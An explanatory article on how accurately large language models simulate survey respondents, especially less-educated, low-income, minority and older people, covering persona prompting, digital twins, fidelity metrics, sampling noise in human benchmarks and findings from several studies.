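# How accurately language models simulate underrepresented and older people

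## How does a language model stand in for a survey respondent?

A simulated respondent is a large language model prompted to answer a survey as a particular kind of person, such as a retired nurse in Ohio or a 25-year-old man who never finished school. Researchers call a set of them a silicon sample or a synthetic sample. Their appeal is mostly that they save time and money. As *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes it, a survey of real people can take months and thousands of dollars, while approximating one with a language model takes minutes and a few calls to the model.

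Much of the cost of a real survey goes to finding people and getting them to take part. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling describes how its staff draw home addresses at random, send letters by post, and take answers by telephone as well as online, because some groups of Americans are reluctant to fill in a survey on the web. People who avoid the web have probably also written less of the text that language models learn from. A group is underrepresented if it wrote a smaller share of a model's training text than its share of the population. Few researchers can measure authorship directly, so studies often use social disadvantage as a proxy.

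### What the model learns from text

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, split into words and parts of words called tokens, by having it predict each token from the ones before. When a prediction is poor, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. The trained model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the preceding text. After "I am a strong Republican, and in 2016 I voted for", it gives "Trump" a high probability, but if "Republican" is changed to "Democrat", it gives "Clinton" a high probability instead.

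At this stage, the model picks up opinions without being deliberately taught them, because people who write about their lives also write what they think in the same text. But people also write a great deal about groups they don't belong to, and training doesn't separate what older people write from what others write about them.

This first pass produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The developer trains it on examples of good replies, collects people's judgements of which replies are better, and adjusts the parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. This helps survey researchers, because an assistant will usually follow an instruction to pick one option and stop. But the probabilities now reflect both the original text and how the developer wants an assistant to sound, which is different from what a 72-year-old in Ohio thinks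 about banks.

### One interview, step by step

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, asks people how much confidence they have in banks. Chen and colleagues put the same question to simulated respondents.

The researcher first writes a profile of the respondent. For the American questions, Chen and colleagues used age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party identification. A prompt might describe a 72-year-old white woman from the Midwest with a high-school diploma, moderate views and no party affiliation. Some researchers address the model as "you", and others write the profile in the first person.

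The prompt then contains the question, the answer options (here "a great deal", "only some" and "hardly any") and an instruction to reply with one of them.

There are two common ways to get an answer from the model. The first is to let the model generate it. Generation involves a random draw from the token probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "only some" on one run and "hardly any" on the next. The researcher runs it many times and counts the answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At zero, a hundred runs will nearly all give the same answer, while at a higher setting the answers vary more. Some of the variety in a silicon sample therefore depends on the temperature the researcher chooses, and there is no particular reason for it to match the variety among real women of 72.

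Instead of drawing an answer, a researcher can read the probabilities directly if the model's developer makes them available. Suppose the model gives "a great deal" a probability of 0.10, "only some" 0.50 and "hardly any" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over words that aren't answer options. The researcher discards that 0.20 and divides the other probabilities by 0.80, which gives 12.5%, 62.5% and 25%.

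Finally, the researcher repeats this for a few hundred or a few thousand other profiles, groups the answers by age, race or education, and calculates the share of each group that chose each option. Checking whether those shares are accurate requires a human benchmark, a survey in which real people answered the same question. Fidelity is how closely the model's answers match the human ones, and researchers can measure it for a single person, a group or the whole population.

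None of these steps has a standard form. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tests four of the decisions researchers make: which model to use, what temperature or reasoning effort to set, how much demographic detail to supply, and how to present the rating scales to the model. Two teams can therefore report on "silicon samples" of the same population but have used rather different methods.

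### Persona prompting, digital twins and direct estimation

The interview above is an example of persona prompting, in which the researcher lists the attributes of the person the model should answer as. These attributes affect how accurate the answers are. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) recounts an analysis of the European Social Survey in which the simulated averages for different countries bore no relation to the real ones when the prompt left out the country (a median correlation of -0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52, but the match was still far from perfect and varied considerably from one survey item to another.

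A list of attributes fits thousands of people equally well. To simulate a specific person, researchers build a digital twin by giving the model that person's earlier answers, or an interview transcript, along with the profile. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, that lets anyone build twins of more than 2,000 people from their survey answers, and an earlier project that built over 1,000 twins from interviews. A twin should match the person it is based on, whereas a persona need only be typical of its group. Twins still fall short of that standard, according to a study Gupta (2026) reported on for Science News in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

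In direct estimation, the researcher asks the model what percentage of Americans over 65 would choose each answer to a question, such as how much confidence they have in banks, without asking it to play a respondent. Some studies fall between role-play and direct estimation. Chen and colleagues used one prompt that asked for a single answer and another that asked for a probability for each option. In a *Nature* study led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, as summarised by Steve Bickley of QUT, an Australian university, researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical people and asked it to estimate how they would respond in 70 real American experiments, which had involved almost 120,000 participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the results. Bickley adds that a system that predicts human responses doesn't necessarily understand human behaviour.

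The distinction matters because direct estimation is openly a forecast, while a silicon sample looks like a poll. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026), though sceptical of simulating respondents in general, doesn't object to using a model to predict an election, because the prediction can be checked against the ballot count. How people feel about something today is less well defined, and it is much less clear what a simulation of it would measure.

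### Where the idea came from

The founding study, *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2023. It used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which is now many generations old. Argyle and colleagues proposed that GPT-3 had many biases, rather than the single bias critics usually spoke of, and that each resembled the outlook of some part of the population. They also proposed that the right profile would bring out the matching bias. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in groups of real people.

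They knew that internet users are not a cross-section of the public, and they had an answer to this. Write V for a vote and B for a person's background. The overall vote is then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

or in words, the vote within each kind of background, weighted by how common that background is. GPT-3's own weights P(B) come from whoever wrote the text. Argyle and colleagues replaced them with the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey of voters, creating one simulated respondent for each human one.

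Suppose a fifth of adults are over 65, and 60% of them favour a candidate, compared with 40% of everyone else. The candidate's true support is then 44%. If only a twentieth of the text comes from people over 65, the unweighted model gives 41%, and restoring the proper weights brings the total back to 44%. But if the model also wrongly puts older people's support at 80%, the total comes out at 48% even with perfect weights. Weighting corrects the share of older people in the sample, but not the model's errors about what they are like. Argyle and colleagues said the method holds as long as the model gets P(V | B) right.

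"Out of One, Many" tested GPT-3 in three ways. In the first test, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged a mixture of these and human-written lists. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans. In the second, GPT-3 completed a sentence about how a survey respondent had voted. The average probability it gave to a Republican vote was 39.1% for 2012, compared with 40.4% in the ANES; 43.2% compared with 47.7% for 2016; and 47.2% compared with 41.2% for 2020. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended. In the third, GPT-3 received a participant's answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. Pairs of answers were associated nearly as in the human data, with an average difference in strength of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

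The 2020 estimate missed by six points, which is a large error for a poll. The match was much better for individual votes, with correlations of 0.90 or above in all three years. However, the profiles included party identification and ideology, and it is easy to make a decent guess at how a conservative who is a strong Republican will vote. The match clearly failed only for pure independents, whose party label doesn't help predict their vote. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents are hard for anybody to predict. That is true, but we would also expect this failure if the match in other groups came mostly from the party label.

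Argyle and colleagues wrote of using simulation to learn about small groups defined by combinations of traits, such as Black immigrants or female Republicans. A national survey of a thousand people will include too few Black immigrants to say much about them, whereas a silicon sample can include as many as the researcher generates. Their first study cost $29 to run on GPT-3. They advised researchers to establish the model's fidelity for the topic and groups concerned, then use the simulation to try out question wordings and find promising relationships before paying for human participants. But checking fidelity for a rare group requires a decent human sample of that group, and the lack of one was the reason for simulating it.

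Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, later removed the need for real individuals' profiles. They took the overall distribution of eight attributes in the ANES sample, drew each attribute at random to invent 5,441 people, had GPT-3.5 vote as each of them, and tallied the votes. Over ten runs, Joe Biden's share in 2020 came out between 56.6% and 58.0%, against about 58.9% among the real respondents. Since they drew each attribute separately, some of the invented people must have had unlikely combinations of attributes, such as committed liberals who identify as Republicans. The total was close anyway, which suggests that an accurate total is weak evidence that the simulated individuals are realistic.

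According to Chen and colleagues, later studies soon found that simulated answers misrepresent the variation within a population, that models reflect some groups' opinions more than others', and that answers can shift when researchers reorder or relabel the options. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a faster and a slower way of producing samples with GPT-5.4, a newer model, and finds that samples from both still differ meaningfully from the human samples.

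### Who uses simulated respondents in 2026

By October 2026, Recht counted several start-ups and hundreds of research papers devoted to silicon samples. Chen and colleagues list the customers as product teams deciding which features to build, marketers testing messages and estimating demand in different segments, and policy analysts gauging how a population might react before committing money.

According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, proposals to use simulated respondents in marketing research mostly concern early stages such as pretests and pilot studies. One example is a method PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes a free reply about a product, and software converts the reply into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, the simulated rankings of what people would buy reached about 90% of the reliability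 that humans show when they answer twice. The developers have an interest in reporting a high figure. The figure also measures how products were ranked, so it could be right even if the answers for older shoppers were poor.

Politics is the other active area. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examined whether simulated personae could mimic human respondents in polling before the November midterm elections in the United States. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) reports on simulated focus groups for political campaigns. Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher whom Karpas interviewed, would let a campaign use them for low-stakes brainstorming about a message, but not to learn how voters make sense of politics or to decide on something like an alliance with another party.

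Established survey organisations have mostly avoided replacing respondents with language models. Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*), though its researchers do experiment with the technique. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports poor results from digital twins. NORC states its position in the title of *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*.

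If a company or campaign still goes ahead with simulated respondents, a decent average over the whole population is of little help when the decision concerns pensioners, or people without a degree. The simulated answers could be less accurate for such a group than for others, meaning that the shares choosing each option are further from the truth. They could also be less varied, meaning that the simulated members resemble one another more than the real members do. A simulation can get a group's average right and still lose its variety. If half of a group of real people answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5, a simulation in which everybody answers 3 has the right average but none of the disagreement. The evidence therefore has to be checked for differences between groups in both accuracy and variety.

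## How is accuracy for a group measured, and what can the measure hide?

Suppose ten people over 65 answer the question about confidence in banks, and a researcher simulates the same people in two ways. The counts below are made up.

| | A great deal | Only some | Hardly any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Simulation A | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Simulation B | 0 | 5 | 5 |

### Matching individual people

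Individual accuracy is the share of people whose own answer the simulation reproduces. The table alone isn't enough to calculate it, because it doesn't list who gave which answer. If simulation A's single "a great deal" and four of its eight "only some" answers match what those people really answered, and the other five answers are wrong, accuracy is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

However, writing "only some" next to all ten names also scores 50%, without a language model. Simulation A's improvement over always guessing the most common answer is therefore zero. Subtracting the score from such guessing matters a lot when comparing groups, because raw accuracy depends on how much the members of a group agree. If 80% of one group give the same answer and only 45% of another do, guessing the most common answer scores 80% and 45%. The method looks much worse for the second group, even though it used the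 same kind of information about both.

Chen and colleagues used a slightly harder test. They found the most common answer for each demographic group in half of their real respondents, then used that lookup to predict answers in the other half. On the General Social Survey, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time. None of their four language models beat it, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, which asks about values in dozens of countries, the lookup scored 38.8%, and the models scored between 17.0% and 24.9% when they had to give a single answer. The models still did worse on the value questions when near misses got partial credit. The best model was off by 1.83 scale points on average, compared with 1.74 for the lookup.

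Studies of digital twins sometimes report a ratio instead. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* cites a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey for the twins built from interviews. This is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a relative accuracy of 85% means the twin got 68% right. The adjustment is fair because a twin shouldn't be expected to be more consistent than the person it copies, but the ratio still needs to be reported beside the score from always guessing the most common answer.

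### Comparing the spread of answers

Most users of surveys want to know the share of a group that holds each view, and don't much care which individual holds it. Total variation distance compares two sets of shares, p and q:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

Simulation A's three shares differ from the real ones by 20, 30 and 10 points. Half the sum is 30 points, a distance of 0.30, so three of the ten simulated answers would have to change to match the real shares. Simulation B's shares differ by 30, 0 and 30 points, so its distance is also 0.30.

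But B is clearly worse. It turns three people with a great deal of confidence into people with hardly any, while A only moves people into the neighbouring category. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, counts how far the answers have to move. A needs three moves of one step each, or 0.3 steps per person. B needs three moves of two steps, or 0.6. Researchers usually divide by the longest possible move, which is two steps here, and get 0.15 for A and 0.30 for B. With K ordered options, let P₁ be the share of real people who chose the first option, P₂ the share who chose either of the first two, and so on, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be the same running totals for the simulation. The normalised distance is then the average gap between the running totals, leaving out the last, which is always 100% for both:

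$$\text{normalised distance}=\frac{|P_1-Q_1|+|P_2-Q_2|+\dots+|P_{K-1}-Q_{K-1}|}{K-1}$$

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked Bielik, a Polish model, how important God is in the life of an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among real men in this group, 37% chose 10 and the rest spread their answers across the scale, while 90% of Bielik's answers were 5. The normalised distance between the two sets of answers was 0.365.

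Earth mover's distance makes no sense for options without an order, such as political parties. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) therefore uses total variation distance for election surveys and earth mover's distance for a Pew survey, and computes both separately for each group.

Some studies only check whether the most common simulated answer is also the most common real one. Simulation A would pass that check perfectly, despite a total variation distance of 0.30. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) reject the check because it misses such differences and treats small and large errors the same.

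The last basic measure concerns two groups at once. Suppose that 20% of people under 65 have a great deal of confidence in banks, so that the real gap between old and young is 10 points. If the simulation gives 10% for both groups, the simulated gap is zero and the error in the between-group difference is −10 points. In general, with m for the simulated figure and h for the human one,

$$\text{error}=(m_{\text{old}}-m_{\text{young}})-(h_{\text{old}}-h_{\text{young}})$$

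Chen and colleagues also divide the simulated gap by the real one, so that a value of 2 means the simulation doubled the gap.

### Accuracy, variation and structure

Subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's is enough to compare two groups, but a survey split by country, age, sex and education can produce hundreds. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a summary with three parts, each ranging from 0 to 1.

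Accuracy is 1 minus the normalised earth mover's distance between a group's real and simulated answers, averaged over all groups.

The second part is the amount of between-group variation, which they call adaptability. They take every possible pair of groups, measure how far apart the two groups' answers are, and find the median. They do this once for the real answers and once for the simulated ones, and divide the simulated median by the real one to get a ratio A. The score is the smaller of A and 1/A, so a simulation that halves the differences and one that doubles them both score 0.5. (How much the members of a single group differ from one another is a separate matter, and this score doesn't cover it.)

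The third part, structure, measures how well the simulation reproduces which groups are alike. It is the correlation between two rankings of all the pairs of groups from most to least similar, one for real people and one for the simulation. A negative correlation counts as zero.

The Population Fidelity Score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$\mathrm{PFS}=(S_{\text{accuracy}}\times S_{\text{variation}}\times S_{\text{structure}})^{1/3}$$

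The score is the geometric mean of accuracy, variation and structure, so a good result on one part can't make up for a near-total failure on another, and a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. For example, an accuracy of 0.83, variation of 0.80 and structure of 0.06 give a score of about 0.34, whereas their ordinary average would be 0.56. The accuracy and structure figures are the medians over the 164 runs that da Silva and colleagues evaluated, and the variation figure is illustrative.

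They illustrate this with three imaginary groups, A, B and C, whose real averages on a 0 to 10 scale are 4, 5 and 6. All three simulations below reproduce the total population exactly.

| Simulation | Accuracy | Variation | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group gets the overall distribution | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences between groups are too large | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
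| B and C have each other's answers | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy alone can't separate these. The combined score can, but it can miss reversed differences between groups. If the simulation swaps A and C instead of B and C, the distances between pairs of groups still match the real ones exactly, so variation and structure are both a perfect 1.00. Accuracy drops only to 0.87, and the combined score is 0.95. A simulation that swaps the opinions of old and young people would score higher than one that only exaggerates the gap between them. Anyone using the framework should also check the direction of the differences they care about.

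*Beyond the Mean* (2026) instead treats individual fidelity and the match in overall shares as separate measures. It uses "structural fidelity" for whether the simulation reproduces the relationships between respondents' characteristics and their answers, so "structure" has a different meaning in each of the two papers.

### Giving every group the average answer

A method that ignores demographics can score above 0.83 on accuracy. Da Silva and colleagues tested one that gives every group the survey's average distribution of answers. Its accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and it equalled or beat the language model in 157 of the 164 runs. Its Population Fidelity Score is zero because it produces no differences between groups.

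Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, ran a similar comparison on three narrow American demographic groups whose results had not been published, so a model could not have memorised them. Using the national figures for each group gave an average error of 7.0 points. Simulating the groups gave an average error of about 7.7 points, even with the better of two prompting methods each time. The difference is small and three groups are very few, but a simulation of a group should beat a method that ignores the group. The result goes against Doudkin's commercial interest in synthetic panels.

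The baseline also affects how to read a gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose 50% of people nationally give a certain answer, compared with 52% of graduates and 35% of people who left school early. A language model that only repeated the national average would be wrong by 2 points for graduates and 15 for early leavers. It would appear to simulate graduates far more accurately, even though it had no information about either group. The baseline's error therefore has to be calculated separately for each group, and the useful figure is how much the simulation improves on it.

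### Errors that cancel or disappear

Averages can also hide large errors for a small group. If a simulation is wrong by 12 points for a tenth of the population and by 2 points for everyone else, the average error is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3 points, which looks respectable. The estimate for the whole population can even be exactly right while the estimates for both groups are wrong. If the simulation is 9 points too high for the tenth and 1 point too low for everyone else, the errors cancel when weighted by group size.

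Weighting the two groups equally would raise the average error from 3 points to 7, but with fifty equally weighted groups, a large error for one group would again have little effect on the average.

The same thing happens when researchers average over answer options. Doudkin asked simulated Americans which of 13 life events had happened to them. With two of five models, no simulated respondent reported visiting an emergency room, though 22.1% of real respondents did. Because the error is averaged over 13 options, this omission adds only 1.7 points to it.

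Measuring the difference between groups can also hide errors. If 60% of older people and 45% of younger people support a policy, and a simulation gives 70% and 55%, it is wrong by 10 points for each group but gets the 15-point gap exactly right. If it gives 65% and 40% instead, it is wrong by only 5 points for each group, but the gap grows to 25 points. A study needs to report accuracy both for each group and for the difference between them, because neither implies the other.

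### Noise in the human benchmark

A human benchmark is a sample, so it will usually miss the true figure by a little. Suppose that exactly half of a group supports a policy and that the simulation also gives exactly half. The simulation is perfect. But if the benchmark contains n members of the group, then on average it will differ from the simulation by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\times\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

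where q is the true share. Doudkin uses this formula for the noise in simulated answers, and it works the same way for human ones. With 50 respondents the perfect simulation appears to be wrong by 5.6 points. With 1,000 respondents it appears to be wrong by 1.3 points.

A representative survey of a thousand people includes only about 50 members of a group that makes up a twentieth of the population. Because of sampling error, the measured error for that group will be over four times that for the majority, even if the simulation is flawless for both. Averaging over a hundred questions doesn't remove the effect, since absolute errors are never negative and can't cancel. A researcher who ranked the groups by measured error would wrongly report that the simulation is biased against the minority.

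Even large surveys can measure small groups imprecisely. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 points for the full sample. A group making up 1% of that sample would have 51 members and a margin of about 16 points. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) measured the error for the worst-estimated group when researchers use each small group's answers without adjustment. That error was 78.2 points with 50 people in the whole sample and 27.1 points with 800. Partial pooling, which pulls a small group's estimate towards those of similar groups, cut these errors to 38.9 and 19.5 points.

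Noise can make a simulation look slightly less accurate for the minority when its true errors are equal, but it can't create a large gap at the sample sizes in the example. If the true error is 4 points for both groups, the measured errors average about 6.5 points for the minority and 4.0 for the majority. If the true error is 15 points for both, they average about 15.1 and 15.0. Noise can't account for most of the overall error either. In *Synthetic social data* (2025), samples of 16 real people came closer to the full human result than the models did in over 86% of comparisons.

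Suh and colleagues compared real respondents with a random resample of themselves and got an earth mover's distance of 0.031 on one set of Pew questions. This is effectively the floor, since no simulation can be expected to do much better. Guessing that every option is equally popular gave a distance of 0.178, and the best ordinary prompt gave 0.138, a little over a quarter of the way from guessing to the floor. These figures are averages over 22 groups, so comparing groups requires a separate floor for each.

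Confidence intervals show how uncertain each group's score is. Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled each group's human answers 1,000 times and recalculated the distance each time. The 95% interval was about 0.30 wide for groups of about 10 people, nearly a third of the whole scale, and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. They chose the worst-served groups by ranking them on the lower end of the interval, so a group made the list only if even the low estimate of its error was high. This method can leave out a small group whose true error is high.

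Intervals don't fix the upward bias itself. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, but the algebra is the same for simulated respondents. If a researcher summarises the inequality between groups by the variance of their scores, then on average

$$\text{measured variance}=\text{true variance}+\text{average sampling variance}$$

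In one simulation by Lum and colleagues, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%. Noise alone would give their measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. To correct for this, Lum and colleagues estimate the variance due to noise and subtract it. Resampling the data to compute a confidence interval adds more noise, which must also be subtracted. When the groups were truly equal, ordinary 95% intervals for the variance never contained the correct value, zero, in 1,000 attempts, while intervals with both corrections contained it over 99% of the time. On real American income data, the ordinary method showed a clear difference between racial groups and between age groups in how often a classifier correctly identified high earners. With the correction, Lum and colleagues could no longer rule out that there was no difference.

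The same idea works for a single group's squared error. If 60% of 50 real people support something and the simulation gives 50%, the measured error is 10 points. Its square is 100, and sampling noise accounts for about 49 of that. Subtracting the noise leaves about 51, and the square root of that is a corrected error of about 7 points.

The simplest remedy is to compare samples of equal size, for instance by drawing 50 people at random from every group and repeating the draw many times. Noise then inflates all the scores by a similar amount, though not an identical one, because noise also depends on the true share. With 50 people, it is about 3.4 points when the share is 10% and 5.6 when it is 50%. Shrinking the majority's sample also discards information, so interviewing more members of the minority is better if there is money for it.

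Researchers often drop or merge the smallest groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele left out 9 of their 72 combinations of country, sex, age and education because each had fewer than 10 people, and 7 of the 9 were American. They also dropped social class, since many upper-class groups had fewer than five members. This is statistically reasonable, but it means the people surveys reach least often can be missing from the evidence on whom models simulate badly.

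### Checks that need few human answers

If a group is hard to survey, there may be no decent benchmark for it. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) designed checks for this situation that need no human data. They had models rate how harmful various claims were, on a six-point scale, as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If simulated men give a claim 2 on average and simulated women give it 4, the average person's rating should fall between those two, so a 5 shows that something has gone wrong.

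This is the weak test of logical consistency. The strong test also requires the mix of men and women to stay the same from claim to claim. Suppose men rate one claim 2, women rate it 4, and the average person rates it 3, which implies an even split. On the next claim, men's rating is 3, women's is 5, and the average person's is 4.8, which implies that nine people in ten are women. Each set of ratings is possible alone, but the two sets can't describe the same population.

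Neumann and colleagues tried this on four divisive topics, with 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. Only 12 combinations passed the weak test when the threshold was 80% of claims, and only 19 were compatible with any fixed mix of men and women.

A model that gives men and women nearly the same ratings can fail even the weak test by chance. If all three averages are really equal and only random noise separates them, the average for the "average person" falls between the other two only a third of the time. Some of the failures may therefore come from models that erased the gap between men and women, which is a fault on divisive topics, but a different one from incoherence.

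A second check directly measures the gap between groups' answers. Men and women should agree that a circle is round and differ on claims about abortion. None of nine models got both right. One version of GPT-3.5 showed a 0.72-point gap between men and women on the obvious claims, while GPT-4 correctly showed no gap there but almost none on abortion either. Where the expected gap is less clear, a small human survey can supply it, and the researchers collected about 1,600 ratings for this purpose.

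Passing one kind of check doesn't guarantee passing the other. After Neumann and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims, its gaps matched expectations on every topic they tested, but its score on the weak consistency test fell from 44% to 19%. A model can also be perfectly consistent but wrong about everybody. For example, it could put men at 2, women at 4 and the average at 3 when the real figures are all above 5. The checks can rule out a simulation early with little effort, but one that passes them still needs a human benchmark.

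## Which social groups are simulated least accurately?

Studies most consistently find that language models simulate people with less education least accurately. Some tests also find larger errors for people with low incomes or no job, for Black Americans and other racial and ethnic minorities, and for Republicans. But many of these results come from experiments that didn't ask the model to simulate any group, so they don't directly measure how accurately it can do so.

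In a default-answer test, researchers ask the model a survey question without describing a respondent, then compare its answers with those of each group. Suppose 70% of graduates and 50% of people without degrees support a policy, and 70% of the model's default answers support it. The default answers match graduates but are 20 points too high for people without degrees. The model might still simulate people without degrees accurately, since adding a persona to the prompt could lower the share to 50%.

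When groups disagree, a model's default answers can't match all of them, so a test of those answers will always find some group less well matched. This matters for simulation when adding a persona to the prompt changes the answers too little. Suppose 70% of graduates and 50% of people without a degree support a policy, and the model's default answers show 70% support. If adding "no degree" to the prompt only lowers support to 65%, the simulation matches graduates exactly but is still 15 points too high for people without a degree. Default answers can therefore suggest which groups will be simulated poorly when personas have little effect, but only a test with personas can confirm it.

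### Whose opinions the default answers resemble

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early comparison, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, on subjects from abortion to automation. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer option, then used the normalised earth mover's distance to compare these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The newest models were from the GPT-3.5 generation, so the scores are out of date.

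Overall, the models' opinions differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' differ from Republicans' on climate change. The base models came closest to the views of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The models that OpenAI had tuned on human judgements came closest to those of liberals, people with higher incomes, the well educated and the non-religious. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups roughly match the people OpenAI had hired to judge replies, who were mostly young and had degrees. Both kinds of model poorly matched the views of some other groups, including widowed people and those over 65.

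Post-training also made the answers much more uniform. One tuned model's answers showed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, who was then president, while real opinion was deeply divided. That figure was too high for every group, including Democrats, whose real views were only the closest to it.

Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025), in *Implicit bias in digital health*, looked for similar gaps in newer models and in several countries. They put each of 42 World Values Survey questions 100 times to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, in English and in Chinese. The prompts did not describe a respondent. The study is about health attitudes, but many of the questions cover topics such as family, social trust and technology, which Gao and colleagues treat as stand-ins for attitudes to health.

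Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, another way to compare two sets of shares. With p for the human shares, q for the model's, and m for the average of the two,

$$\text{distance}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}}$$

Like total variation distance, it is 0 for identical answers and 1 for answers with no overlap, and it ignores the order of the options.

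The models simulated university-educated people more accurately than everyone else in all eight combinations of model and language. For GPT-5, the median score was 0.65 for people with a university education and 0.58 for those without. GPT-5 in English and Qwen 3 in both languages simulated low-income people significantly less accurately, but the other five combinations did not. Accuracy was about the same for men and women.

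The default answers were closer to those of people aged 50 and over than to those of younger people in all eight combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in five. But 50 is a low threshold for old age, so this doesn't contradict the poor result that Santurkar and colleagues found for people over 65.

The article has some reporting errors. Its text gives the two GPT-5 medians for English prompts with a test statistic of −5.25, but its table lists −5.25 under Chinese and −4.63 under English. Either value would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the direction of the education gap isn't in doubt, but it is unclear which language the medians belong to. Gao and colleagues also say they accessed the models in May 2024, before any of the four had been released.

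A bigger problem is that the scores, like raw accuracy, partly measure how much the members of a group agree, because the models gave their most common answer to an average question more than 80% of the time. If a model always answers yes, and 80% of graduates and 60% of other people say yes, it scores 0.67 for graduates and 0.51 for the others, a larger gap than Gao and colleagues measured. They found that scores rose with the level of agreement on a question, but they did not adjust for this when comparing education groups. So the models' most common answers may be closer to graduates' opinions, or graduates may agree with one another more on these questions.

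The average pattern also reverses on some questions. On one item, respondents chose whether the government should prioritize higher health spending or lower taxes. About 75% of low-income people chose health spending, compared with 55% of high-income people. With a Chinese prompt, DeepSeek-V3 chose it 72% of the time, which is 3 points from the low-income figure and 17 from the high-income figure. Qwen 3 chose it every time, which is also closer to the low-income figure.

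### Telling the model whom to answer as

Santurkar and colleagues also tried steering their models towards 22 of the groups by including an earlier question and answer that revealed the group, adding a short first-person biography, or instructing the model to answer as a member. Most of the models improved somewhat, but by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they simulated least accurately by default mostly remained the least accurately simulated.

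Personas have a much larger effect on newer models. In a small side experiment, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the profile of a Lebanese woman over 50, and its score for that group rose from 0.32 to 0.66, slightly above the 0.63 that its default English answers scored for Americans as a whole. The scores for American men under 50 and for highly educated Germans also rose. Much of the improvement for Lebanese women may come from naming the country, which also made a large difference in the European Social Survey analysis described earlier. We can't tell from this experiment whether a persona closes the education gap, because none of the three profiles specified a low level of education.

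*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tests this most directly. It gave three leading models personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, then compared their answers with those of the same groups in ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values.

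Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. So the personas didn't close the gap for these groups, whose social disadvantage is used here as a proxy for underrepresentation. Overall, the models' answers for the groups were also less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, as da Silva and colleagues found for most of their runs.

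Comparing the models with the survey's average answer puts the models at a disadvantage, because the average is known only after someone has run the survey, and a company that has already run it has no need to simulate it. A model could also do worse than the average by being wrong about every group in the same direction, even if it got the differences between groups roughly right. But Ratto found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, so the differences were clearly a problem too.

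The models could look worse for disadvantaged groups just because those groups' answers are further from the average. This is quite possible for race, since white people are a majority in both countries and the average answer is usually close to theirs. It is also quite possible for people without work, who are a minority of adults.

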